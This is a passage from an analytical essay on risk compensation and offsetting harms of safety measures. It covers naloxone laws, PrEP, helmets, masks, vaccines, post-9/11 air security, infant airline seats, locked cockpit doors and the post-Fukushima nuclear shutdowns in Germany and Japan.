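There are also reasons to expect little risk compensation from naloxone. A person who has overdosed cannot give himself the drug, so he needs a companion who has it and acts in time. Naloxone also causes very unpleasant withdrawal in people dependent on opioids. *How do naloxone-based interventions work to reduce overdose deaths* argues that the moral-hazard research has not explained in what circumstances access to naloxone would lead to more deaths.

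### How one law can seem to kill and to save

Fentanyl, an opioid far stronger than heroin, spread through the illegal drug supply in the eastern and midwestern United States from about 2013, just as many states were passing naloxone laws. A state was also more likely to pass one when its deaths were already rising. Comparing states with and without a law works only if deaths would otherwise have followed the same trend in both groups.

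Suppose a naloxone law always prevents 10 per cent of overdose deaths, and two states start with 100 deaths each. Fentanyl reaches the first state in the year it passes its law. Deaths there would have risen to 160, but the law holds them to 144. The second state has no fentanyl and no law, and its deaths stay at 100. A researcher who compares the two will conclude that the law raised deaths by 44 per cent.

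Now suppose that fentanyl reaches only the state without the law. Deaths rise to 160 there and fall to 90 in the state with the law, so the law seems to have cut deaths by 44 per cent. The law has the same effect in both cases. Real studies use many states and adjust for other differences, so their errors should be smaller than this, but no one has a good measure of how much fentanyl reached each state in each year. Doleac and Mukherjee's worst result came from a region that fentanyl hit early. They also found hints that naloxone laws increased the use of fentanyl, but the same pattern would appear if the laws and the drug arrived together.

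*Systematic Evaluation of State Policy Interventions Targeting the US Opioid Epidemic, 2007-2018* found that deaths from heroin, cocaine and synthetic opioids such as fentanyl rose after three kinds of law: naloxone access laws, rules for pain clinics, and laws that gave doctors access to databases of patients' prescriptions. It suggests that such policies may have driven people from prescription drugs to illegal ones. This is plausible for the two kinds of law that made pills harder to get, but naloxone laws do not restrict pills. They also seem unlikely to increase cocaine deaths, since naloxone does not reverse the effects of cocaine. Fentanyl mixed into the cocaine supply would better explain the rise in those deaths.

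Besides the difficulty with timing, the laws have only a small effect. In *Expert views on state-level naloxone access laws*, a panel expected pharmacy-based laws to reduce deaths only modestly. Naloxone can be expensive, drug users face stigma at pharmacies, and community programmes are better at reaching the people most at risk. If a law prevents 10 per cent of deaths, an 11 per cent rise in overdoses across the state would cancel the benefit (1 ÷ 0.9 in the break-even formula). That rise is much smaller than the sevenfold rise in exposure needed to cancel the benefit of PrEP, and too small to distinguish reliably from the effects of fentanyl.

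But most people who use opioids do not have naloxone nearby, so they have little reason to change their behaviour. As in the circumcision models, compensation would have to spread well beyond those protected to cancel the gain. The offset fraction for naloxone laws is probably below 1, although nobody has measured it well, and the evidence that the laws cause more deaths than they prevent is weak. American overdose deaths fell by about a quarter in 2024, the year after pharmacies began to sell naloxone without a prescription. The supply of fentanyl was changing at the same time, so this fall doesn't settle whether wider access to naloxone saves lives either.

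### Is "risk compensation" the right name?

Rojas Castro and colleagues want HIV researchers to stop using the term "risk compensation". They point out that people raised the same fear about the contraceptive pill, treatment for syphilis, clean needles for drug users and vaccination against HPV, a virus that can cause cancer. In their view, the fear is closely tied to moral judgements about sex, and people have used it to argue for withholding protection from those who need it most.

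They also argue that a change in behaviour alone is not evidence of compensation. PrEP is meant to prevent HIV, so it fails only if the change makes it less effective at doing so, and this has not happened. Many users had not relied on condoms before taking PrEP. In interviews with 41 participants in the English trial, only half said they had begun to take more risks. Users in another study described relief from constant worry about HIV, a benefit that infection counts do not measure.

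The last point is a good one, and resembles Henderson's defence of faster driving. A man on PrEP who prefers sex without condoms and accepts a higher chance of chlamydia may be better off even though he gets more infections.

But changing the name would not remove the extra infections. A partner who catches syphilis may not have accepted the added risk, and clinics still need to know how many tests and treatments to plan for. Rojas Castro and colleagues accept that behaviour needs study. They would use PrEP appointments to offer regular tests and advice from other PrEP users, partly because many people eventually stop taking PrEP and then need another way to protect themselves.

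## Helmets, face masks and vaccines

Opponents of bicycle-helmet laws argue that cyclists feel safer in helmets and ride more dangerously, which cancels the protection. Health officials had a similar worry about face masks in 2020, as some researchers later did about COVID-19 vaccines. The catastrophe here is one person's serious head injury or fatal infection, although an epidemic can also be a disaster for a whole society. Researchers have tested for risk compensation in these cases many times and found it much less often than people feared.

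### A bicycle helmet at a computer

Gamble and Walker (2016), in *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, told 80 people they were taking part in an eye-tracking study. About half wore the eye tracker on a bicycle helmet and the rest on a baseball cap. Everyone then pressed a button to pump up a balloon on a screen. Each pump earned pretend money, but the balloon burst at a random point between 1 and 128 pumps, wiping out the winnings for that round. In the rounds without a burst, helmet wearers averaged 40.4 pumps and cap wearers 31.1. Helmet wearers also scored higher on a questionnaire about thrill-seeking.

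The helmet could not protect participants from losing pretend money, and nobody had described it to them as safety equipment. Gamble and Walker suggested that wearing it had unconsciously reminded participants of safety and made them bolder in general, an effect psychologists call priming. If so, people could compensate for a safety measure without being aware of the measure, contrary to Hedlund's first condition.

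There are good reasons to doubt this. Radun and Lajunen, in *Bicycle helmets and the experimenter effect*, point out that the experimenters who fitted the headgear knew the purpose of the study and could have passed on their expectations. The participants may also have been students who knew about Walker's earlier helmet research. Finally, average winnings in this game are highest at 64 pumps, and the helmet wearers came closer to that number than the cap wearers did, so their play was not reckless.

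Schmidt, Kessler and colleagues (2019), in *Wearing a bike helmet leads to less cognitive control*, tried to repeat the result with a different game. Forty people chose between a gamble that paid either 11 cents or nothing and a safer one with the same average payout. Helmet wearers did not take more risks overall or report a greater desire for thrills. But when the alternative was the safest one used in the game, they chose the 11-cent gamble 49 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for the others.

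The experiment was too small for the lack of an overall effect to mean much. With 20 people in each group, it had only about a 44 per cent chance of detecting an effect as large as the one Gamble and Walker reported.

*Do Religious Primes Increase Risk Taking?* was a much larger test of a similar idea, that reminders of God lead people to take more risks because they expect divine protection. It repeated two of the nine studies in which an earlier team had reported this effect, using 1,104 people, and did not find it. That many people, split evenly into two groups, would give about a 90 per cent chance of detecting an effect only a third as large as Gamble and Walker's. Any effect of the reminders is therefore probably very small.

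Alempaki and co-authors likewise found no systematic effect of priming on attitudes to risk in experiments with more than 1,900 people. Priming may still influence other behaviour, since Dai (2023) pooled 351 studies in *Priming Behavior* and found a moderate average effect. But the larger experiments on risk make it likely that the helmet result was due to chance or the experimenters' expectations.

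### Helmets on the road

Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues (2019), in *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour*, reviewed 23 studies of whether helmet wearers take more risks. Eighteen did not support the idea, three had mixed results, and two, both from the same laboratory, supported it. One of these two was the balloon experiment. In the other, Walker rode his own bicycle and found that drivers left less room when overtaking him if he wore a helmet. That would be compensation by drivers rather than cyclists. A later analysis found that the difference appeared only when drivers were already more than two metres away.

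In ten of the 23 studies, helmet wearers behaved more safely than other cyclists. Careful people are more likely to buy a helmet, so this doesn't show that helmets make people careful. Among 22,814 Spanish cyclists injured or involved in injury crashes, the odds of wearing a helmet were 37 per cent lower for those who had broken a traffic rule. With a difference this large, helmet wearers could be taking somewhat more risks than they would without a helmet and still behave more safely than other cyclists.

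Only three of the studies compared the same cyclists with and without a helmet. In one, 35 people rode 0.4 kilometres downhill in Oslo. Those who normally wore helmets rode more slowly without one, while the others rode at about the same speed either way. The experimenters interpreted this as risk compensation. Esmaeilikia and colleagues disagree because the theory predicts that people will speed up when they put on a helmet, which is different from slowing down without one.

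The disagreement matters because habitual wearers may have sped up gradually as they got used to helmets, which a single short ride could not detect. Sundfør, Fyhri and colleagues (2016), in *Still no risk compensation for bicycle helmets*, therefore gave people who did not normally wear helmets time to get used to them. These cyclists still did not slow down when they took the helmets off. The experiment covered only short-term habits, so it does not show what happens over several years.

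A helmet law offers a better test of how reluctant wearers behave. After the Australian state of New South Wales made helmets compulsory, a survey showed that the share of cyclists aged 16 or over who wore one had risen from 25 to 77 per cent, and that cyclists obeyed the traffic rules slightly more often than before. Esmaeilikia and colleagues left this survey out of their count because it had not been peer reviewed, but it includes many people who would not have chosen to wear a helmet.

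Some evidence does suggest that people take more risks when they wear helmets. Vertlib and colleagues cite a study in which cyclists who always wore helmets reported more risky situations than those who did not, though the helmet wearers may simply have ridden more. They also cite research in which motorcyclists with helmets tended to ride faster.

Büth, Barbour and Abdel-Aty (2023), in *Effectiveness of bicycle helmets and injury prevention*, reviewed earlier meta-analyses and found that helmets help in crashes of every type and severity. Crash data, like the police reports on seat belts, cannot show whether wearers crash more often. But *Bicycle helmets are associated with fewer and less severe head injuries* cites evidence that helmet laws reduce the total number of head injuries, which would include those from any extra crashes. Laws may also reduce head injuries by discouraging cycling,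 although the same paper reports that any such effect fades.

### Face masks

Millest, Saeed and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of face-covering use on adherence to other COVID-19 protective behaviours*, reviewed 47 papers on whether masks made people neglect other precautions. They rated nine as high quality, 33 as medium and five as low. The table shows the main results, in which a "natural experiment" compares places or periods with different mask rules.

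| Behaviour and type of study | Less careful with masks | No change, or it depended | More careful with masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a distance, laboratory experiments | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| Keeping a distance, field experiments | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Staying at home, natural experiments | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Not touching the face, field and observational studies | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Washing hands, surveys and one natural experiment | 0 | 1 | 3 |

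The laboratory and field results on distance are almost opposite. In most of the laboratory experiments, people chose on a screen how far they would stand from a computer-generated figure, which could not infect them, and they chose to stand closer if it wore a mask. One of these experiments also measured how far away people would normally stand. They kept that distance from masked figures and stood further from unmasked ones, so the masks had not made them stand closer than usual.

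In the field experiments the virus was real, and most people did not know they were being studied. Four of the six experiments measured distance with electronic sensors, and all four found that people kept at least as far apart when someone wore a mask. In a randomised trial in Bangladesh, people kept further apart in areas where a programme encouraged masks. Only one field experiment found some sign of compensation, and only among men. These results deserve more weight than the laboratory ones for predicting what people do in a shop or a queue.

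The evidence that masks led people to leave home more often is stronger. *Health Behaviours among Travellers Regarding Risk Compensation Following COVID-19 Vaccination* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) cites an American study that estimated people spent 11 to 24 minutes less at home under mask orders. But the effect of masks is hard to isolate, because governments often changed several rules at about the same time and people also reacted to the number of infections. Leaving home can also be a benefit, like the quicker journeys that Henderson counted in favour of safer cars, although people could infect someone else on each trip.

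People in Denmark paid less attention to keeping their distance when masks became compulsory on public transport. They paid more attention when the government extended the rule to bars and restaurants, and more again when it covered all indoor public places. A mask rule may reassure people at first, but a stricter one may also remind them that the danger is serious.

### Vaccines

Some people feared that HPV vaccination would lead to more unprotected sex. Mantzari, Rubin and Marteau (2020), in *Is risk compensation threatening public health in the covid-19 pandemic?*, looked at systematic reviews of the evidence. According to King's College London's summary of the findings, *Existing evidence suggests face coverings do not lead to false sense of security*, vaccinated people had less unprotected sex, judging by their rates of sexually transmitted infection. Vaccinated people may have been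 more cautious to begin with, so the vaccine need not have caused the difference, but a large rise in risk-taking would have been hard to miss.

The HPV vaccine also gives people little reason to change their behaviour. It protects against cancers that usually appear decades later, and it doesn't prevent pregnancy or most other sexually transmitted infections. PrEP removes the more immediate fear of catching HIV, which may be why its users caught other sexually transmitted infections somewhat more often.

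COVID-19 vaccines seemed more likely to cause compensation, because people had spent months avoiding one another and wanted to stop. Ioannidis (2021) warned in *Benefit of COVID-19 vaccination accounting for potential risk compensation* that riskier behaviour could erode the benefit, especially for less effective vaccines. By the break-even formula for PrEP, a person with 90 per cent protection would need ten times as many exposures to return to their old risk. A person with 50 per cent protection would need only twice as many, and many people could easily double their contacts after a lockdown.

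Yang and colleagues surveyed 602 travellers at a Chinese railway station, only 23 of them unvaccinated, and reported no evidence of compensation after vaccination. Of the vaccinated travellers, 61 per cent always wore a mask when travelling, against 52 per cent of the unvaccinated. Because so few were unvaccinated, the margin of error on that difference runs from about 12 percentage points lower among the vaccinated to 30 points higher, so the results do not rule out a substantial fall in mask-wearing.

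*COVID-19 vaccination, risk-compensatory behaviours, and contacts in the UK* found that people's behaviour was generally unrelated to whether they themselves had received a dose. But in all four nations of the UK, people took more risks as the share of vaccinated people around them rose, even after the researchers adjusted for changes in the rules. Comparing people by their own vaccination status would miss this pattern.

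The weather and people's patience, among other things, also changed as vaccination spread, so vaccination may not have caused all of this. But if people respond to how risky things seem in the community as a whole, vaccinated and unvaccinated people will relax their precautions together. A study comparing the two groups will then find no difference, however large the response is.

### Why backfires are easier to remember

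Knowing how often earlier safety measures backfired helps predict whether a new one will. Memory is a poor guide to this base rate because a measure that backfires makes a better story than one that works as planned. For example, the Peltzman effect has a name and is taught in textbooks, but there is no famous name for the ordinary result in which a measure such as a car door beam saves about as many people as engineers expected.

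*Risk compensation and bicycle helmets* (Radun, Radun and colleagues, 2018) traces how one doubtful result spread. A study in Bordeaux had recorded men riding at 19.2 km/h with helmets and 16.8 km/h without. It had not measured how fast the men rode before they got helmets, so the difference may have arisen because they wore helmets on longer, faster rides. Even so, 15 of the 20 publications that cited the study presented it as evidence of risk compensation, and only two were critical. Two of the critique's own authors had made the same mistake in an earlier report. The Bordeaux researchers had said that the effect was unlikely to cancel the benefit of helmets.

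Publicity can also claim more than a result supports. The University of Bath's *Helmet wearing increases risk taking and sensation seeking* suggested the balloon experiment might have implications for battlefield decisions.

The resulting bias can be large. Suppose 10 out of 100 safety measures backfire, and researchers write about eight of those but only nine of the 90 that don't. Someone who reads all 17 accounts will see a backfire rate of 47 per cent, when the true rate is 10 per cent.

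Systematic reviews reduce this bias by including every study that meets set criteria, even if its results are unremarkable. They can't eliminate it, since researchers mostly study measures already suspected of causing compensation, and journals may reject unremarkable results. Esmaeilikia and colleagues counted two supportive studies out of 23, but many of the studies addressed different questions and some could not have detected compensation, so this 9 per cent share isn't the probability that helmets cause it.

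Supporters of a measure can make the opposite mistake by welcoming a finding of "no evidence of compensation" without asking whether the study was large or long enough to detect any.

### What a wrong prediction can cost

Early in 2020 the World Health Organization and several governments advised healthy people not to wear masks in public. Millest and colleagues cite the organisation's 2020 guidance as a source of the worry that masks would create a false sense of security. Officials also advised against masks because they wanted to save scarce medical masks for hospitals and doubted that masks would do much for the general public. By July, more than 160 countries required or recommended face coverings.

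Mantzari and colleagues argue that unfounded fears of risk compensation threaten public health when they delay measures like masks. Nobody knows how many infections this fear caused, but a simple calculation shows how much harm delay can do. Suppose masks would lead each infected person to infect 10 per cent fewer people. After ten rounds of infection, or roughly two months, new cases would be about 65 per cent lower than without masks (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If compensation halved the effect to 5 per cent, new cases would still be about 40 per cent lower. A government that withholds masks for those two months because it fears compensation loses the whole benefit, just as it would if compensation cancelled the effect entirely (an offset fraction of 1).

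The fear that masks would make people less careful had some basis. Riskier behavior can easily cancel a small benefit, as with naloxone laws, and the studies of people leaving home suggest that contacts could have risen somewhat. But governments could have recommended masks, monitored contacts, and limited crowded gatherings if contacts rose.

Mantzari and colleagues went further, calling risk compensation theory a "dead horse" that needs burying, according to the University of Cambridge. That is too strong, given the evidence from the Munich taxi drivers and from the racing drivers who had more accidents in safer cars. Dismissing the theory would also have been misleading in the pandemic, when people seem to have responded more to the general level of danger than to their own masks or vaccines.

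## Air travel and driving after 11 September 2001

Airport security can do harm by substitution, if it pushes travellers out of planes and into cars. More people then die on the roads, even if nobody drives any worse. This differs from the worry about helmets, masks and vaccines, which was that protected people would become bolder. The catastrophic harm here is a hijacking or bombing, which can kill a planeload of people or, as on 11 September 2001, about 3,000. Road deaths, the everyday harm, happen one or two at a time all over the country.

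Americans flew less after the attacks because they were afraid, and later also because new security checks made flying slower. Only the road deaths caused by the checks offset the safety they provide. People who drove out of fear would have done so even if the government had changed nothing, so their deaths are part of the harm caused by the attacks.

### The risk of each mile

The risk of driving grows with distance, while most of the danger of flying comes at take-off and landing. The *American Scientist* article "Flying and Driving after the September 11 Attacks" (2003) therefore compares the risk of a whole flight with that of driving one kilometre. From 1992 to 2001, a passenger on a non-stop flight with a major American airline had a 78.6 in a billion chance of dying, including the deaths on the four hijacked planes. A driver on a rural interstate, the safest kind of road, had a 4.4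 in a billion chance of dying per kilometre. One flight was therefore about as dangerous as an 18-kilometre drive. Driving the length of an average flight, 1,157 kilometres, was about 65 times as dangerous as flying it. For flying to be as dangerous as driving, hijackers would have had to repeat the attacks about once a month.

Rates per mile show a similar gap. *Comparing the Fatality Risks in United States Transportation Across Modes and Over Time* (Savage, 2013) gives 7.28 deaths per billion passenger miles in cars and light trucks from 2000 to 2009, and 0.07 on commercial flights. The flight figure appears to leave out the hijacked planes, but adding their 232 passengers raises it only to about 0.10. In 2023 the rates were 5.3 and 0.03, according to USAFacts' *Is flying safer than driving?* An airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people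 (Gigafact, 2025). If that had happened in 2023, the rate for flying would still have been about a fiftieth of the rate for cars.

### Deaths from fear

Gigerenzer (2006), in *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, estimated how many Americans died on the road because they were avoiding planes. Airline passenger miles were 20 per cent lower in October 2001 than a year earlier, and still 12 per cent lower in December. Nobody recorded how many of the people who stopped flying drove instead, so Gigerenzer checked traffic figures for extra driving. In the first eight months of 2001, Americans drove 0.9 per cent more miles than a year before, which was normal growth. Growth rose to 2.8 per cent in the last three months of the year, stayed near 3 per cent until September 2002, and then dropped to 0.5 per cent. On rural interstates, which carry much of the long-distance traffic, growth rose from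 1 per cent to 5.2 per cent after the attacks.

Gigerenzer compared each month's fatal crashes with the average for the same month in 1996 to 2000. Early 2001 had about nine more fatal crashes a month than that average, so he raised the baseline by nine. Fatal crashes exceeded this baseline in each of the 12 months after the attacks, by 317 in the rest of 2001 and by 1,188 from January to September 2002. At 1.06 deaths per fatal crash, these 1,505 extra crashes amount to 1,595 extra deaths. By Gigerenzer's count, this was six times the number of people who died on the four planes.

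The additional traffic can explain only about half of these deaths. Americans were driving about 2 per cent more than normal growth would predict, and about 42,000 people a year died on the roads. At average risk, the extra driving would therefore add about 840 deaths a year, or fewer if it was mostly on interstates.

### Was it really people who had stopped flying?

*Driving under the influence (of stress)* (2009) reanalysed the data for the last three months of 2001 and found no significant national rise in miles driven or in road deaths. It did find more deaths in the Northeast, the region nearest the attack on New York, and more fatal accidents there in which police cited someone for alcohol or drugs. It attributes both increases to people driving worse under stress. Evidence from Israel supports this explanation. *Terror attacks influence driving behavior in Israel* (Stecklov and Goldstein,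 2004) found that fatal accidents rose by 35 per cent three days after terror attacks, and few of those drivers can have been driving instead of flying.

But a real increase of 2 per cent could easily go undetected in three months of data. The extra deaths occurred in many Midwestern states as well as in the Northeast, and driving increased most in states with a lot of highway per person, as one would expect if people were replacing flights with long drives.

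Sivak and Flannagan (2004), in *Consequences for road traffic fatalities of the reduction in flying*, used the trend earlier in 2001 as their baseline and estimated 1,018 extra deaths in those three months, about three times Gigerenzer's number. Most of these deaths were on local roads, and pedestrians and cyclists accounted for a disproportionate share. Long drives that replace flights are mostly not on local roads, so the switch from flying to driving may not explain most of the deaths.

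The lost air traffic sets a rough upper limit on the deaths that substitution could have caused. On Savage's figures, airlines carried about 180 billion passenger miles in an average quarter and lost about 16 per cent of their traffic, or roughly 30 billion miles, in the last quarter of 2001. If people had driven all of those miles at the average risk, about 220 of them would have died, plus perhaps 50 pedestrians and others outside their cars. Substitution therefore cannot account for 1,018 deaths, and it probably cannot account for all of the roughly 340 that Gigerenzer's method gives for the same quarter. Over the whole year, it probably caused some hundreds of deaths rather than 1,595.

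Even this is an inference from national totals, which cannot show that the people who died would otherwise have flown. A comment on Gigerenzer's earlier work, *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents*, raises the question of whether the argument is an "ecological fallacy", the mistake of drawing conclusions about individuals from group figures.

People who avoid a form of travel out of fear do not always switch to a more dangerous one. After bombs killed about 200 people on commuter trains in Madrid in March 2004, Spaniards took fewer trains for about two months. *Avoiding the Death Risk of Avoiding a Dread Risk* found no accompanying rise in road deaths, and Gigerenzer reports that highway traffic fell. He suggests this was because Spaniards depended less on cars than Americans did, had better public transport and were more used to terrorism.

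### Deaths from baggage screening

Before the attacks, airports screened only about 5 per cent of checked bags. Congress then required them to screen every bag by the end of 2002. At most airports passengers had to take their luggage to a separate screening area, before or after checking in.

In *The Impact of Post-9/11 Airport Security Measures on the Demand for Air Travel*, Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon (2007) could separate the effect of screening from that of nationwide fear because airports began screening at different times. New York's Kennedy airport, for example, began in October 2002 and Atlanta only around the end of the year. If passenger numbers fell at Kennedy relative to Atlanta in between, screening was a likely cause. They also looked at passengers who were changing planes, who used the same airports and flights but did not go through security there, so screening should not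 have affected them.

Baggage screening reduced the number of passengers starting their journeys by about 6 per cent overall and 9 per cent at the 50 busiest airports. On trips of under 500 miles from those airports, which people can most easily drive, the number fell by about 16 per cent. The number of connecting passengers did not fall significantly, and neither fares nor flight schedules explained the result. The federal takeover of passenger screening had no clear effect on demand.

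A modest delay could plausibly reduce air travel by 6 per cent. Blalock and colleagues put the full cost of a typical one-way trip, including the traveller's time, at $330. An extra half-hour at the airport adds $12.50 to that cost, or 3.8 per cent. Earlier research suggested that each 1 per cent rise in price reduces air travel by at least 1.6 per cent, so a half-hour delay would reduce it by about 6 per cent.

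They then estimated the number of additional road deaths. Screening deterred 3.2 million trips in the last quarter of 2002, averaging 2.7 flights each. In a separate study of the period after the attacks, they had found 15 more driving deaths for every million fewer passengers boarding flights. Multiplying the three numbers gives about 129 deaths.

This estimate is probably too high because it applies the fall in demand to the whole quarter, but 33 of the 50 busiest airports had not begun screening by 19 November. It is an estimate for a full quarter of screening everywhere. The figure of 15 deaths per million is also hard to believe. At about 720 miles per flight, the deterred trips come to 6.2 billion passenger miles. If everyone had driven them, about 55 people would have died, including people outside the cars. The higher figure probably includes deaths from stress after the attacks,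 in which case the estimate for screening includes some of the harm from fear.

Schneier (2013), in *Excess Automobile Deaths as a Result of 9/11*, quotes an essay that attributes 500 or more extra road deaths a year to airport security. This appears to be a quarterly figure of 129 deaths multiplied by four. But Blalock and colleagues could not measure any effect after the first quarter of 2003, and they expected passengers to return as airports made security less inconvenient.

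If half of the deterred travellers drove and the rest stayed at home, three full months of screening would lead to about 25 to 30 more road deaths. A bomb on an average flight would kill about 100 passengers, so screening would have to prevent roughly one such bombing a year to offset the road deaths, and nobody knows how many it prevented.

Airports can also reduce the harm while keeping the checks. By the end of 2003, seven airports had machines that screened bags out of sight after passengers handed them over at the ticket counter, which added no delay. *An assessment of the impacts of inspection time on the airline industry's market share after 9/11* simulated travel on selected routes and estimated the airlines' share at 32 per cent with two-hour inspections and 49 per cent with ten-minute ones. Cutting inspections from twenty minutes to ten brought travellers little further benefit.

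### Why infants may still fly on a parent's lap

In the United States, children under two can fly free on a parent's lap, without a restraint of their own. In 1997 a White House commission recommended that every infant have a suitable restraint. The Federal Aviation Administration considered a rule but withdrew it in August 2005 (*Child Restraint Systems*, 2005). The agency argued that parents who had to buy another ticket might drive instead.

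UCSF's *Airline infant safety seat rule could cause more deaths it prevents* (2003) describes a calculation of how many families would have to switch from flying to driving for the rule to cause more deaths than it prevented. Young children took about 6.5 million flights a year, and the break-even point was about four extra road deaths in ten years. Road deaths would exceed that number if more than 5 to 10 per cent of the families drove, depending on the distance. The researchers assumed that parents would drive carefully and mostly on interstates, with about 70 per cent fewer deaths per mile than the national average.

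Savage's figures give a similar result. A rate 70 per cent below his average for cars is about 2.2 deaths per billion passenger miles. If 500-mile drives replaced 5 per cent of the flights, children would travel about 160 million more miles by road each year, and between three and four of them would die in ten years. If two parents travelled with each child, about 11 people would die in that time, including the children, so the rule would do more harm than good even if only about 2 per cent of families switched.

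A rise in fares could easily have that effect. Many airlines sold half-price tickets for infants, according to Associated Press' *FAA Decides Children Under 2 Won't Need Plane Tickets* (2005). Even at half price, a baby's ticket would raise a couple's total fare by a quarter. The price response that Blalock and colleagues used implies that such families would then take 40 per cent fewer trips by air. That estimate may be too high for such a large price rise, but the 2 per cent would be reached if only one in twenty of the deterred families drove instead.

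An FAA update on the U.S. Department of Transportation's website (2011) predicted a much worse outcome, with a seat requirement causing a net increase of 72 deaths over ten years, or 115 over fifteen. If the seats themselves would have saved about four lives in ten years, the offset fraction is about 19, an extreme backfire. To cause that many deaths, more than a third of families would have to switch from flying to driving, assuming careful drivers and 500-mile trips. With average drivers, about a tenth would be enough.

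The benefit is small because few infants die in crashes that they could have survived in a seat. The FAA counted nine deaths of children under two since 1978, of which seats could have prevented three. The NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents, pointed out that a requirement could also protect children on non-airline flights. In 2003 alone, 622 people died in general aviation, which includes private flying. The FAA's forecast covered only airlines, and it remains untested because without a rule nobody could observe how many families would have driven instead of flying.

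### Locked cockpit doors

After the attacks, regulators also required airlines to fit reinforced cockpit doors that pilots could lock from the inside. The doors did not delay passengers, so they gave nobody a reason to drive instead. But on 24 March 2015, when the captain of Germanwings Flight 9525 left the cockpit, the co-pilot locked him out and flew the plane into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The crew had an emergency code to open the door if the pilots lost consciousness, but someone in the cockpit could block it, to keep out hijackers who had forced a crew member to reveal the code.

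This was an engineering side effect, because the feature that kept hijackers out also kept the captain out. It led to another rare catastrophe rather than a gradual rise in small accidents that regulators could watch for. The doors would save as many lives as were lost if they prevented one attack on the scale of 11 September for every 20 crashes like this one. Many airlines responded by requiring two people in the cockpit at all times, without weakening the door, though some later dropped the rule.

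## Nuclear shutdowns after Fukushima

When Germany and Japan shut down nuclear reactors after March 2011, power companies and governments chose what replaced the nuclear power. Almost everyone in both countries had to live with that choice, whereas travellers who stopped flying after 2001 decided for themselves whether to drive. The catastrophic harm is a reactor accident, which can make a whole region uninhabitable, and the everyday harm is deaths from air pollution and from indoor heat and cold.

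On 11 March 2011 a tsunami cut off the power for cooling the reactors at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, and several of them melted down. Before the accident, Japan got about 30 per cent of its electricity from nuclear power. It shut its reactors in stages, and by May 2012 none was running. Power companies restarted old fossil-fuel stations, and the government asked everyone to use less electricity.

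Before the accident, Germany got about a quarter of its electricity from 17 reactors. An earlier government had planned to close them all by 2022, but Angela Merkel's government had recently extended the lives of the newest into the 2030s. Four days after the tsunami, her government permanently shut eight reactors, and it soon restored the 2022 deadline for the rest. The last three closed in April 2023. Reversing the extension brought the closures forward by roughly ten years.

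### What replaced Germany's reactors

In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020) estimated how each power station would have run if the reactors had stayed open. They did this because a comparison of German coal use before and after 2011 would also reflect the rapid growth of wind and solar power and the falling price of coal. They trained a random forest, a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees, on about 4.5 million hourly records from 2015 to 2017 to predict a station's output from demand, weather, fuel costs and the other stations available. To account for imports, they also treated each border connection as a power station.

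They then ran the model twice for every hour from 2010 to 2017, once with the closures and once with the closed reactors running at 80 per cent of capacity. On records not used to train it, the model explained 61 per cent of the variation in stations' hourly output and 93 per cent of the variation in their yearly output.

The closures removed 53.2 billion kilowatt-hours of nuclear electricity a year. Hard coal replaced 28.5 billion of this, net imports 10.2 billion and gas 8.3 billion. Most of the rest came from lignite, or brown coal. Jarvis and colleagues estimated that the added air pollution caused more than 1,100 extra deaths a year, based on the extra fuel burned at each station, the station's reported emissions and estimates of the harm such emissions do.

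Nobody counted these deaths. More than 900,000 people die in Germany each year, and a rise of about 0.12 per cent would be too small to distinguish from normal variation. Both the everyday harm and the harm from a catastrophe therefore have to be calculated here, whereas in the earlier cases the everyday harm was mostly recorded.

As a check, Jarvis and colleagues used air-quality monitors near the power stations to estimate the pollution. This roughly halved the estimated cost of the deaths, which implies about 540 deaths a year. That figure is probably too low, because it assumes that only people within 20 kilometres of a station breathe its smoke. The higher figure relies partly on health estimates published by Europe Beyond Coal, a campaign group. The method produces no standard errors, so neither figure has a proper margin of error.

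The first version of the study put the total cost of the closures at $12.2 billion a year, including more expensive electricity and climate damage. The final version, *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (Jarvis and colleagues, 2022), lowered this to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year. If the estimate of deaths fell in proportion, it would be roughly 300 to 800 a year, though some of the revision may come from a change in the value placed on each life.

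### Hot rooms and cold homes in Japan

Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, used regional differences in Japanese electricity price rises to estimate how far people cut their use and whether more of them then died in very cold weather. In winter, a 10 per cent price rise reduced electricity use by 1.2 to 2.5 per cent, and deaths on very cold days increased. They found no such increase on hot days.

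The study covered cities. *Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) calculates that the study's results imply about 1,100 deaths a year when scaled up to the whole country. But the paper attributes over half of the price rise to more expensive imported fuel and a renewable energy surcharge, neither of which He and Tanaka think the accident caused. On that view, the shutdown caused only about 500 of the deaths a year.

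He and Tanaka studied the energy-saving campaigns. Each summer the government set regional targets of up to 15 per cent, based mainly on how much nuclear power each region had lost. The average target was 10 per cent in Kansai, which had got 51 per cent of its electricity from reactors, and 3.4 per cent in Chubu, which had got 9 per cent from them. Officials advised people to use fans, or to set air conditioners no lower than 28°C. In the Tokyo and Tohoku areas, the average setting rose from 24.1°C to 26.4°C in the first summer.

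He and Tanaka found that hot days became deadlier after 2011 in regions with higher electricity-saving targets, as would be expected if saving electricity is dangerous. With the average target of 8.2 per cent, a day with a mean temperature above 30°C caused about 0.25 extra deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 0.09 without a target. They estimate that the campaigns led to about 7,710 deaths a year, all among people over 65 and about 60 per cent of them in summer.

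The effect is unlikely to be a coincidence. When He and Tanaka shuffled the targets at random 1,000 times, only about 1 per cent of the shuffles produced an effect as large as the real one. For days between 25 and 30°C, which account for most of the summer deaths, the margin of error is about a quarter of the effect either way. The national total is less certain, because it rests on the assumption that the effect was the same everywhere and in every year.

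It is also unclear how much life the victims lost. He and Tanaka checked whether heat had merely brought deaths forward, but they looked only over two months. They assumed that each victim would otherwise have lived about 14 more years, the average for Japanese people over 65. Heat tends to kill the frailest, so the true loss was probably smaller.

The 1,100 deaths from higher prices should not be added to the 7,710, because the price rise was one reason people saved electricity. He and Tanaka estimate that the price rise explains 10 to 30 per cent of the saving in summer and 40 to 70 per cent in winter. This may be why Neidell and colleagues, who looked only at prices, found deaths in cold weather but not in hot weather.

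### Deaths from the evacuation

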